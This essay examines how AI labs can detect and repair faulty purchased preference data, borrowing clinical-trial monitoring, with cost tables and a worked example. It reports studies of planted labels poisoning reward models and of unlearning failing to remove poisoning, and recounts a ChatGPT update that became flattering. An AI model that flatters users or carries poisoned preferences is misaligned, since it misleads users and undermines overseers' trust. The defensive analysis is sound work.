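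The week 3 lot had 10,000 pairs, so the filter removed 600. If most of the copied labels were among those 600, the lab may have little to repair. The lab can check this only if it kept that version of the filter.

### What the lot changed

The simplest test is to retrain the reward model without the lot, which costs far less than retraining the chatbot. But any two reward models will disagree about some answers, even if both had good data, so for comparison the lab should also train a few versions that each leave out 9,400 pairs chosen at random.

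A fault concentrated in one kind of test pair may not show up in the overall average. Suppose the model trained without week 3 changes its verdict on 4.1% of all test pairs, and the models trained without randomly chosen pairs change theirs on 3.6% to 4.3%. Among pairs in which one notice contains an invented fact, the only kind for which the lab had written a special rule, removing week 3 changes 19% of verdicts, while removing random pairs changes about 5%.

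A lab can't retrain a model once for every suspect record. Influence functions, which Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted from statistics in 2017, estimate the result without retraining. If a model learned from $n$ records, removing record $z$ changes its error on a chosen test answer by about

$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{n}\, g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_z$$

Here $g_z$ describes how the error on record $z$ changes as the model's parameters shift, $g_{\text{test}}$ does the same for the test answer, and $H$ describes the curvature of the overall training error. A negative $\Delta$ means the model would do better on the test answer without the record.

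Computing $H$ exactly is impossible for a large model, so researchers approximate it, as Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic did in 2023 for models with up to 52 billion parameters. In 2025 Taywon Min and colleagues applied influence functions to reward models. They planted labels that favoured long or flattering answers, then used a small set of trusted judgements to find them. A lab with a suspect lot needs to do something similar.

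Influence scores are better at ranking records than at measuring damage. In 2019 Koh and colleagues tested them on whole groups of records, using simple models. The predicted effects tracked the real ones but were often far off in size. Samyadeep Basu and colleagues found in 2020 that the scores can be fragile in deep networks. The formula also covers only one round of training, but the week 3 labels reached the chatbot through a reward model and then through answers the chatbot wrote itself. A lab can use influence scores to decide which labels to re-rate first, but it should retrain the reward model before concluding that a batch did no harm.

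### Repairing the model

The quickest repair is to restore an earlier model. OpenAI did this in April 2025, days after an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It later said that several changes in the update, including giving weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI hadn't bought those ratings from a vendor, but its explanation is one of the few public accounts of a lab tracing a fault in a released model to feedback.

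If the older model is much worse, going back to it isn't practical. The lab can instead train a new reward model without the lot and repeat the later stages, which is the most reliable repair and usually the most expensive. Training the existing chatbot further on corrected pairs is cheaper, but the lab has to test whether the old habit has gone or only become rarer on the prompts it included.

Machine unlearning aims to make a finished model behave as though it had never trained on certain records. In 2021, Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues described an exact method that divides the data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. To remove a record, the lab retrains only the model that used it. But the lab has to set this up before training, and a commercial chatbot is normally one large model.

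Other methods adjust a trained model directly, with less certain results. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues tested several of them on image classifiers and language models, and none reliably removed the effect of deliberately corrupted training data. The same year, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues studied language models that had been adjusted to remove their knowledge of particular texts. The models retained 21% of that knowledge on average, but 83% after compression to 4-bit numbers, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. A learned preference may behave differently from a memorised text, but a lab would be unwise to call a model repaired just because it had used one of these methods.

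Retraining isn't always worth the money. If week 3's data only made the chatbot use a few more bullet points, and a replacement model is due in five weeks, the lab can just leave that week's data out of the replacement's training. Retraining is easier to justify if the chatbot now invents reasons for broken lifts, because landlords would otherwise keep sending out its notices for five weeks.

### Who outside the lab would find out

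The vendor would find out if the lab complained. The vendor's other customers, who may have bought work by the same five raters, probably wouldn't. Nor do the main disclosure laws require the lab to tell the public:

| Rule | Who can read the disclosure | What it covers | Must the lab report a bad lot? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-content summary | Anyone | General descriptions of data sources | No |
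| EU technical documentation | The European Commission's AI Office, on request | How the lab obtained and selected data and detects unsuitable sources | Not specifically |
| EU serious-incident reports, for the most advanced models | Authorities | Serious harm | Only if it contributes to such harm |
| California's AB 2013 | Anyone | Twelve topics about datasets | No |

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires the EU summary. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* lists transparency about training data, including copyrighted material, among its aims. The requirement applies even to open-source models, and providers who continue training after release must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a material change, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI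 Training Data*. Retraining without the week 3 data might therefore lead to a new summary, but not to an explanation of why the lab retrained.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* found 80 summaries and reports problems with vague and incomplete information. It also cites a Euractiv report that the AI Office is investigating compliance. The same group's assessment method, set out in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), starts from the summary's purpose of helping people exercise rights such as copyright and data protection. That purpose has little to do with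 a buyer's concern about fake pharmacists among the people giving feedback.

Even a complete summary would reveal little about vendors. The template requires names for private third-party datasets only if their existence is already public, and Google's summary names none. It mentions "human-preference data" once, as part of the data used late in training, and elsewhere lists data acquired in the course of business or directly from the workforce.

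The technical documentation required by Annex XI of the AI Act includes measures to detect unsuitable data sources, and the form in the voluntary Code of Practice covers the methods and resources used to annotate data. The AI Office could therefore ask a lab how it checks bought labels. The Code also sets deadlines of two to 15 days for reporting serious incidents such as deaths, but these deadlines depend on the harm a model does, so a labelling fault such as five raters copying from a chatbot wouldn't qualify.

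Since 1 January 2026, California's law has required developers to give the sources or owners of their datasets, state whether they bought or licensed the data, and describe the types of labels in any labelled data. The Institute for Law & AI describes the law as narrowly focused on data sources and technical characteristics, so it doesn't cover raters' qualifications. OpenAI's disclosure lists only broad groups, including "users and human trainers" (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), although "sources or owners" could be read as requiring vendors' names. The law has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably have to sue under its general law on unfair competition.

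The duty to publish may not survive in its present form. xAI sued over it in December 2025, and in March a court denied the company's request to block enforcement. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not ruled by 28 November, so the duty remains in force for now.

### What labs volunteer

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average score fell from 58 the year before to 41, though the team had replaced more than half the indicators and made others stricter. Three of the indicators concern people who produce data, covering the largest sources of this data, the instructions the company gives, and the workers' pay, location and protections.

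The average score on the wider group of 12 indicators about acquiring data was 31%. IBM scored 100%, Google 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI 0%. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on all three indicators about human work.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, one of the score sheets behind the index, quotes the system card for OpenAI's o3 model, which mentions only information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The system card for Claude 4 mentions data-labelling services and paid contractors. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* also records Anthropic's answer that it uses several outside vendors and that further details are proprietary. Anthropic's standard services agreement requires crowd-work vendors to meet minimum expectations for workers' wellbeing, but only to "consider implementing" best practices.

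A company can score well on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) without knowing much about its suppliers. It gets the point for labour practices if it admits that it isn't aware of them, and can generally get credit if it states that a contract forbids disclosure. The index therefore measures openness, and a high score is not evidence of good data. It also has no indicator for faulty lots. Only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% in 2024.

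### The case for confidentiality

Labs defend this secrecy on security and commercial grounds. Google argued in Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* that detailed reporting about training datasets can create security vulnerabilities. xAI, which sued over California's training data law, calls its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It told the appeals court that rivals could learn what to collect from even a partial account of its sources. The judge who refused to block the law complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

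The argument is stronger for feedback data than for web pages, because an order for tenancy-law rubrics, for example, reveals a weakness in the next model. As with sponsors' audit reports, a lab forced to publish every fault might also stop looking for them. An early announcement could ruin a vendor over a suspicion that turns out to be wrong.

These are reasons to withhold instructions, subjects and unproven accusations, but totals reveal very little. Every six months, a lab could publish a summary like this invented example: it accepted 212 lots from nine vendors and rejected 11; it later found faults in four accepted lots, two involving copied answers, one false credentials and one a conversion error; and one released model needed repair. A vendor could publish the same figures across all its customers. If it has only two or three customers, it should wait a year or combine several periods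 so that nobody can guess which customer received a faulty lot.

The Partnership on AI's draft template for voluntary reports could include these figures. It currently covers a company's policies on data work, internal governance and dealings with vendors. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that greater transparency helps people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. The number of faulty lots would be more useful for those decisions than further mention of "human trainers".

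### What a fault costs the people responsible

A drug regulator can reject data, as happened to the makers of generic medicines after the Synapse inspections, and it can also act against individuals. Under the US regulation 21 CFR 312.70, the FDA can disqualify an investigator who repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules or submits false information, after giving them a chance to respond. It lists disqualified investigators publicly and examines every application that contains their data. If the remaining evidence is too weak, it can withdraw a drug's approval. A lab runs the same test when it retrains without week 3, but here a public authority runs it and everyone who relied on the investigator is affected.

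A data vendor mainly risks a refund and a lost customer. Suppose it saves $60,000 by not checking credentials for a $500,000 order, with a 10% chance of being caught. If the only penalty is a full refund, the expected cost is $50,000, so skipping the checks pays. If the vendor has also sold work by the same people to five other labs on the same terms, and has to tell all of them about the skipped checks, the refunds total $3 million and the expected cost rises to $300,000.

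Heavier penalties also give a vendor more reason to hide the faults it finds. A contract can reduce this problem by setting lower penalties for faults the vendor reports than for faults the buyer discovers. A vendor that reports a fault promptly might only have to replace the labels, while one that conceals it would refund the whole order and contribute to the cost of retraining.

A shared public list of banned raters would be a bad idea, because a mistaken ban, like those Scale made, could shut an honest person out of the whole trade.

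### The fault report

The comparable control is a report that both companies fill in, with deadlines that start when either of them has a reasonable suspicion. For week 3 it might run as follows:

| Working days | Who | What |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Vendor or lab, whichever suspects first | Tells the other which lot and rater codes are in doubt |
| 3 | Lab | Stops further training on the lot and looks up the affected models in its register |
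| 10 | Vendor | Warns other customers who bought work by the same raters |
| 20 | Vendor | Reports the cause, with evidence, and what it has changed |
| 30 | Lab | Reports what changed when it retrained the reward model, and decides whether to repair the chatbot |
| 90 | An outside auditor | Re-rates a new lot to see whether the remedy worked |

Suppose the vendor finds that all five raters began copying in the week it cut the target time from four minutes a pair to 90 seconds. Dismissing them would not fix the cause, because their replacements would face the same target. The corrective action is to replace the labels, and the preventive action is to restore the four-minute target.

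The warning on day 10 needn't identify the lab. Each customer has its own codes for raters, so the vendor can send another buyer the codes that buyer uses, the dates and the suspected fault. The vendor should make clear that the fault is only suspected, and must follow up with the result, even if the raters are cleared. The vendor should also have to warn buyers of security breaches that could have altered labels or instructions, just as clause 3.16.1 requires sponsors to report breaches with a significant impact on trial data.

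A vendor that caused the fault might not warn its other customers, and the lab can't warn them because it doesn't know who they are. The contract could require the vendor to deposit its customer list with the escrow company that holds the key to the rater codes. It could also let the auditor instruct that company to notify the customers if the vendor misses the deadline. The other customers would have to agree to this in their own contracts, and a lab that wants to be warned about other customers' lots has a reason to allow warnings about its own.

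## A control plan for one purchase of preference data

No lab can afford every control on every order, so labs have to choose which ones to use. Suppose a lab is buying 50,000 comparisons to train a chatbot to respond safely to dangerous requests. The vendor will deliver them in ten weekly lots of 5,000. Its 200 raters will each judge about 25 pairs per lot, which is a little under an hour's work at R-2081's pace.

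### What could go wrong

Under section 3.10 of the European Medicines Agency's edition of Good Clinical Practice, the sponsor of a clinical trial first identifies the "critical to quality" factors, which are those most likely to affect participants' safety or the reliability of the results. The sponsor then rates each risk to those factors by how likely it is, how easy it is to detect and how much harm it would do.

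This purchase has four such factors:

1. A person made each choice without asking a chatbot.
2. Raters applied the lab's current rules on dangerous requests.
3. Each kind of danger has enough pairs, judged by people who understand it.
4. The lab trains on the label the rater gave.

Whether raters spell their reasons correctly isn't on the list, and the lab shouldn't pay anyone to check it.

| Risk | Likelihood | How easily the lab would notice | Impact |
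|---|---|---|---|
| Raters copy a chatbot's choices | High | Hardly at all | High |
| A rule is unclear | High | With some effort | High |
| Someone unqualified judges a rare danger | Medium | Hardly at all | High |
| Some raters click at random | Medium | Easily | Low on common subjects |
| A conversion program swaps A and B | Low | Easily, from the source records | High |

Engineers often turn such ratings into numbers and multiply them. On a scale of 1 to 3, copying would score 27 and the swap only 3. The cost of a check matters as much as the score, because a lab working down the list might never get to the swap, even though checking for it costs almost nothing.

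Before the order starts, the lab can reduce the risk of badly written instructions by having ten raters try them out on difficult pairs. Brosteanu and colleagues compared monitoring regimes and concluded that no monitoring strategy can make up for a badly designed trial. Monitoring probably can't make up for badly written instructions either.

### Limits, and who acts on them

The standard asks sponsors to set acceptable ranges in advance where these would help control a risk. If a measure goes outside its range, or tolerance limit, the sponsor has to find out whether something systematic is wrong. For this purchase the lab might set these limits:

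| Check | Limit | Who acts | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 gold questions per rater | Fewer than 14 right | Vendor | Holds back the rater's labels and calls them |
| 660 pairs per lot judged by two people | Agreement below 70% | Lab's quality lead | Holds the lot and investigates |
| Every delivered row against its source record | Any mismatch | Lab's engineer | Refuses the file until the vendor explains |
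| 300 records per lot, read by lab staff | More than three clear faults | Lab's quality lead | Has the vendor recheck the lot |
| Number of pairs on each listed danger | Fewer than 50 in a lot | Vendor | Adds pairs to the next lot |
| Peer prediction that allows for a model's labels | Average score halves over three lots | Lab's quality lead | Has outsiders re-rate a sample |

The quality lead should be someone outside the training team who isn't waiting for the data. In clinical trials, a sponsor may set up an independent committee that reviews the results at intervals and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. A committee would be excessive for ten weeks of labels, but one person can do a similar job.

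The 70% limit assumes that careful people agree on 73% of pairs, as OpenAI's raters did. The lab should check this on the first two lots and, if necessary, reset the limit before it sees the third. A sound lot would fall below 70% about one time in 25, and a lot in which a tenth of the labels are random would fall below it about three times in four. Over ten sound lots, the chance of at least one false alarm is about a third. The contract should therefore make a breach a reason to investigate, not an automatic reason to withhold payment.

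Each rater rates only six or seven of the doubly rated pairs in a lot, so it takes about five lots to identify a rater who clicks at random. If the vendor also spread the 20 gold questions evenly, nobody would have answered them all until the last week. The vendor should instead put six in each of the first two lots and one in each later lot. A provisional pass mark of 8 out of 12 would then catch about four in five random clickers after two weeks.

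The peer-prediction check will miss copying that began on the first day, because the score won't fall. The lab therefore needs outside raters for comparison, and the audit can supply them.

The lab can afford one audit, so it should use the statistics to decide where the auditor looks. *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* (Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues, 2015) describes a senior monitor's visits to 21 sites in a large trial. Central statistics had flagged 12 of the sites, and the monitor found problems at 11 of those. The other nine had low scores, but local staff suspected problems there, and the monitor found none at seven of them. The problems were mostly minor signs of sloppy practice. Twenty-one visits is a small sample, but the statistics seem to have been a better guide than the local staff's suspicions.

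### What the plan costs

The gold questions add 4,000 ratings (20 for each of 200 raters), and the second judgements add 6,600 (660 in each of ten lots). The total is 10,600 extra ratings, about 21% of the 50,000 the lab wants.

The median advertised pay for red-teaming and AI safety work open to US residents was $90 an hour on 4 December 2026, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. At 2 minutes 10 seconds a pair, that comes to $3.25 per rating. If the vendor passes on two thirds of its revenue to raters, as Mercor reportedly does, it charges the lab about $4.88 per rating. This is consistent with Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which puts the cost of one human preference at $1 or more and sometimes above $10.

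The table assumes that the lab's own staff and the auditor cost $150 an hour:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 50,000 comparisons | $243,800 |
| Answers to gold questions | $19,500 |
| Second judgements | $32,200 |
| Writing and agreeing 100 gold questions (40 hours) | $6,000 |
| Record checks: one program and 3,000 records read (90 hours) | $13,500 |
| Five paid minutes per rater per lot for questions and rule changes | $22,500 |
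| Audit: 80 hours, plus 1,600 pairs re-rated by outsiders | $19,800 |
| **Total** | **$357,300** |

The controls therefore cost $113,500, which is 47% of the cost of the comparisons and 32% of the total. The 21% figure leaves out more than half of that $113,500. The total depends heavily on the pay rate. At the advertised medians, which ranged from $50 an hour at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery, the comparisons alone would cost from about $135,000 to $406,000.

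Monitoring takes up an estimated 25% to 40% of a clinical trial's cost, according to *Research monitoring practices in critical care research*. This plan spends a similar share, about a third of the budget, on checks. The lab gets some extra training data in return, because it can train on the second judgements as well as the first. Even so, I wouldn't recommend spending that much on checks when the data is about lift notices.

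### A lighter version

For low-risk data, such as comparisons of tone, the lab can drop the audit and the separately paid question time, though someone should still answer raters' questions. It can cut the gold questions to 12 per rater and spread 660 doubly rated pairs over the whole order. It still runs its existing program that compares every row, and it reads 300 records in total. This reduced plan costs about $17,500, or 7% of the price of the comparisons.

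With only 66 doubly rated pairs in each lot, the agreement figure is too imprecise to give the lab early warning of problems. It becomes useful only when the order is nearly complete, and by then the lab has paid for most of it.

Brosteanu's ADAMON study suggests a sensible compromise. In its low-risk trials, each hospital got one scheduled monitoring visit. In its intermediate-risk trials, a monitor came after the first one or two patients and judged whether the hospital had noticeable problems. Hospitals with problems then generally got at least three visits a year, and the others got at least one. A lab could likewise begin with the light version and switch to the full one if the first lot looks bad.

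### Lot 6 falls below the limit

In the sixth week, the two raters agree on only 436 of the 660 doubly rated pairs, or 66%. The quality lead holds the lot and looks for where the disagreements are. Holding the lot starts the deadlines in the fault report.

The label records show that nine raters have sped up from about two minutes a pair to 25 seconds. The lot also includes a new kind of request, from people who want to get past a lock. None of the fast raters' doubly rated pairs was about locks, so the groups don't overlap:

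| Pairs | Number | Agreed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a fast rater | 60 | 31 | 52% |
| About locks | 90 | 45 | 50% |
| Everything else | 510 | 360 | 71% |

The figure in the last row is close enough to 73% that chance could explain the difference. If every row had been that close, the lead would have had another 660 pairs judged twice and accepted the lot if the figure recovered.

It matters that the lead picked the nine raters by their speed, because raters picked for having the most disagreements would show low agreement even if they were only unlucky. When the vendor calls the nine, seven can't explain their choices on three recent pairs. The other two can, and they go back to work.

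The lock pairs are harder to diagnose. The instructions tell raters to reject any answer that "helps someone break into a home". In one pair, a tenant who is locked out asks how to open the door. Answer A suggests calling the landlord or a locksmith, and answer B explains how to slip the latch with a plastic card. Raters who disagree about this may be careless, may read the rule differently or may have different values. The lab can tell these apart by what happens next:

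| | Careless raters | Unclear instructions | Legitimate disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where disagreements gather | Around certain people, on all subjects | Around one kind of request | Around one kind of request |
| Reasons given | Don't fit the answers | Cite the same rule but read it differently | Fit the rules but put different things first |
| Same pair a week later | The choice often changes | The choice may change | The choice usually stays |
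| After the lab clarifies the rule | Little improvement | Agreement rises | Little change |

A third rater reads the 45 disputed lock pairs. In 22, one rater thought the rule covered people locked out of their own homes and the other didn't. The lab decides that the rule doesn't cover them and issues revised instructions. It then tries the new wording on 100 fresh lock pairs, and agreement rises to 73%, which supports the diagnosis.

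In the other 23 pairs, neither answer breaks the rule under either reading. The raters disagree about whether warning a tenant standing in the rain about burglary is prudent or insulting. When they see the pairs again a week later, they repeat 41 of their 46 verdicts. The lab has no view on whether the warning is prudent or insulting, so it keeps both verdicts as a split.

The seven careless raters supplied about 175 labels, which the vendor replaces at its own expense. The lab pays $3,300 to have the lot's 680 or so pairs about locks judged again, because the unclear rule was its own. The other 4,100 or so labels can go into training once the vendor has finished its calls. Finally, the lead records the breach and its causes in the dataset's documentation. The clinical standard requires a sponsor to include important exceeded limits in the trial's final report, and a future user of these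 labels would want the same information.

### Where trials and feedback data differ

A regulator, rather than the sponsor, decides whether a drug goes on sale, and it reads the report that lists those exceeded limits. A lab can ignore its own 70% limit whenever a launch date is close. Gold questions and record comparisons work equally well without a regulator, and a contract can provide the right to audit. But nothing in a single purchase replaces the regulator's power to refuse an application. The lab can only make a limit awkward to ignore, for instance by requiring a named manager to sign a waiver that stays with the dataset.

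Clinical trials also move more slowly. In the trial that Knott studied, routine visits took place every nine months, almost four times the length of this purchase. Automatic checks suit a fast schedule, as does central statistical monitoring, which *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* describes as cheaper than full site visits. Investigations have to take days instead of months, so the plan has to name who decides before anything goes wrong. A conventional audit is announced weeks ahead and reported weeks afterwards, which is too late to do much for the current order, so its findings mainly help the lab decide whether to use the vendor again.

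Ethics committees, informed consent and urgent reports of harm protect participants in clinical trials. There is little need for them in an ordinary purchase of labels, but safety work does require informed consent because raters may spend hours reading about violence or self-harm. They should know this beforehand and be able to stop without losing the day's pay.

A bad safety label might hurt the chatbot's users months later, and they never agreed to that risk. Because nobody could trace an injury to one label, reporting harms case by case, as clinical trials do, won't reveal a bad lot of labels. When a lab rates the impact of a risk, it is guessing what a future model will do.

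A sponsor also fixes its main measure in advance, such as blood pressure after 12 weeks, so that it can't later choose whichever result makes the drug look best. A lab should fix its tolerance limits in advance for the same reason. It can't keep its instructions fixed, because it may learn halfway through that a rule about locks makes no sense, so it has to number the versions and leave out affected pairs when it compares agreement across weeks. A lab also has no equivalent of a trial's final analysis, which gives a result on the agreed measure. Preference data goes into a model along with much else, and no single figure shows whether the purchase succeeded.

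### Why not just test the model?

A lab could skip most of this and test the model it trains. If the chatbot handles dangerous requests well, it may not matter who R-2081 is. *The Hidden World of Large-Model Data* (Z Finance, 2026), a Chinese article on the site Huxiu, reports that large Chinese labs already work this way, training with and without each vendor's data and permanently dropping vendors whose data doesn't help.

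The same article shows how a vendor can get round such tests. It describes a 5-million-yuan order (roughly $700,000) that passed through layers of subcontractors until the people at the bottom received 1.5 to 3 yuan an item. They labelled the first 5% carefully and padded out the rest. In the purchase above, 5% is half of the first lot, so a lab that tested a model on early data and then stopped testing would see only the careful work. The article also accuses data companies of selling reworded test questions, which raise a model's score without much improving the model. It relies partly on unnamed insiders, so it doesn't show how common these tricks are.

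Tests can miss a fault even when nobody is cheating. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company came to release a ChatGPT update that flattered users. The update did well in standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and went ahead.

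This is good evidence that tests miss problems nobody thought to test for. It is weaker evidence for the controls in this plan, because the thumbs-up ratings that contributed to the flattery came from real users who may have sincerely enjoyed it. Gold questions and identity checks wouldn't have helped, but analyzing what the ratings rewarded might have.

Labs should test their models anyway. A test can show that lot 6 did some damage to the model, but the lab can't use it to decide whether to call seven raters or rewrite a rule.

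### Doesn't competition punish bad vendors?

A vendor that sells bad data should lose its customers. The Chinese bans are an example, and large labs that buy every week are well placed to compare suppliers.

The evidence on the other side comes from buyers' experience. Lambert describes vendors repeatedly failing to deliver what they had promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action. Some also advertised customers they had never worked for. Good raters are scarce, so a vendor can stay in business after angering a few buyers, especially small ones.

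Secret bans also work poorly, because the next lab has to discover the vendor's faults at its own expense. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed that when buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, they will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars can stop selling. Careful vendors face a similar problem if they pay for checks that customers can't see. Competition would work better if labs measured quality the same way and published totals for faulty lots.

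### Will feedback from AI replace the raters?

AI feedback is far cheaper than human feedback. Lambert estimates that one judgement from an AI model costs under a cent, so the 50,000 comparisons would cost less than $500. In *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, Lambert says that AI feedback eventually became the default and that models have largely replaced people in writing example answers. Anthropic has used a model to judge answers against written principles since 2022, and programs can check many answers in mathematics and coding.

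People still supply a lot of feedback. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most developers depend heavily on human feedback for alignment and disclose little about the process. Cox's description of thousands of OpenAI contractors and Chinese labs' reported spending with American vendors also suggest continuing demand. Nobody outside the labs knows what share of training feedback comes from people. The share can't be inferred from spending, because at these prices a lab could buy hundreds of AI judgements for the cost of one human judgement.

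Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preferences are noisy but not very biased, while AI preferences are consistent but biased. The main risk of copied labels in this plan is this kind of shared bias. For example, models tend to prefer their own answers, and a lab that used only AI judges might not notice.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports a small comparison of rewards for training two models to write scoring criteria. With a reward based on human preferences, the models' criteria picked the report people preferred 64.6% and 64.8% of the time. Adding rewards for format and for quality as judged by an AI raised this to 65.2% and 65.7%. The researchers concluded that the human signal accounted for most of the performance, but the test measured agreement with people, which gives human preferences an advantage.

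Future preference data will most likely come from a mix of people and models. Ai2's *Hybrid Preferences* describes a way to send some comparisons to people and the rest to a model, and reports good data at a lower cost. Lambert says the best mix sends the hard cases to people.

If the lab in this example sent 45,000 easy pairs to an AI judge, its 200 raters would judge only the 5,000 hardest. The bill would fall, but checking would take a larger share of it. Careful people disagree more on hard pairs, gold questions are harder to write, and a fixed number of double ratings would take up more of the smaller bill. The lab would also test the AI judge against those few human labels, so each bad label would matter more. The lab would need version numbers, stored records and tolerance limits for the judge too, since it can change the judge's prompt just as it can change the raters' instructions.

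### Would labs import the bureaucracy of trials?

Doctors have complained about Good Clinical Practice for years. According to *Academic treatment optimization studies in oncology and internal medicine* (Berdel, Dreyling and colleagues, 2026), Germany's national society for children's cancers had 33 open studies of how best to use existing treatments in 2002 and two in 2017. New EU trial rules took effect during that period. Berdel and colleagues acknowledge that the timing doesn't prove the rules caused the decline, and the number of drug trials under the new rules rose from 0 to 16.

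Berdel's own approximations for later-stage trials at several hospitals give an idea of the burden:

| | Before 2004 | After 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from protocol to first patient | 3 months | Over 2 years |
| Cost | Under €50,000 | About €500,000 |
| Paperwork | About 200 pages | Over 3,000 pages |

These are one researcher's recollections, and the article argues for lighter rules, but even half that increase would be alarming.

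Part of the trouble seems to be how people apply the standard. Four cardiology organisations argued in *Randomized Trials Fit for the 21st Century* that institutions are inflexible and over-interpret the standard, and that recent streamlined trials have complied with it. The current edition puts more weight on proportionality. Galio (2026), in *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*, expects the edition's focus on critical factors to cut unnecessary work, though he is a vice president at Veeva, which sells software for trials. *Large simple randomized controlled trials*, however, says it is unclear how much the new edition will help, and notes that contract research organisations have an interest in keeping trials complicated. A firm that audits data vendors would have a similar interest in keeping audits complicated.

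Clinical trials have also spent heavily on removing random errors, which is the wrong priority because random assignment already spreads those errors over both groups of patients. The main trials behind FDA approvals cost a median of about $19 million, according to *Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer*.

A lab can use the randomisation and skip most of the proofreading. It should shuffle which answer appears first and assign pairs to raters at random, so that one rater's habits aren't concentrated in one subject. This costs nothing and makes the comparisons in lot 6 much easier to interpret. Pairs about rare dangers shouldn't be assigned at random, because the lab wants specialists to judge them.

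The lab also needs a way to remove checks, because someone will propose a new one after every fault and nobody gains much by proposing to drop one. Under the clinical standard, sponsors should periodically review whether their controls still work and matter. At the end of the order, the quality lead could list what each check found and how long it took. If reading 3,000 records took 50 hours and revealed only spelling mistakes, the lab can read 300 for the next order.
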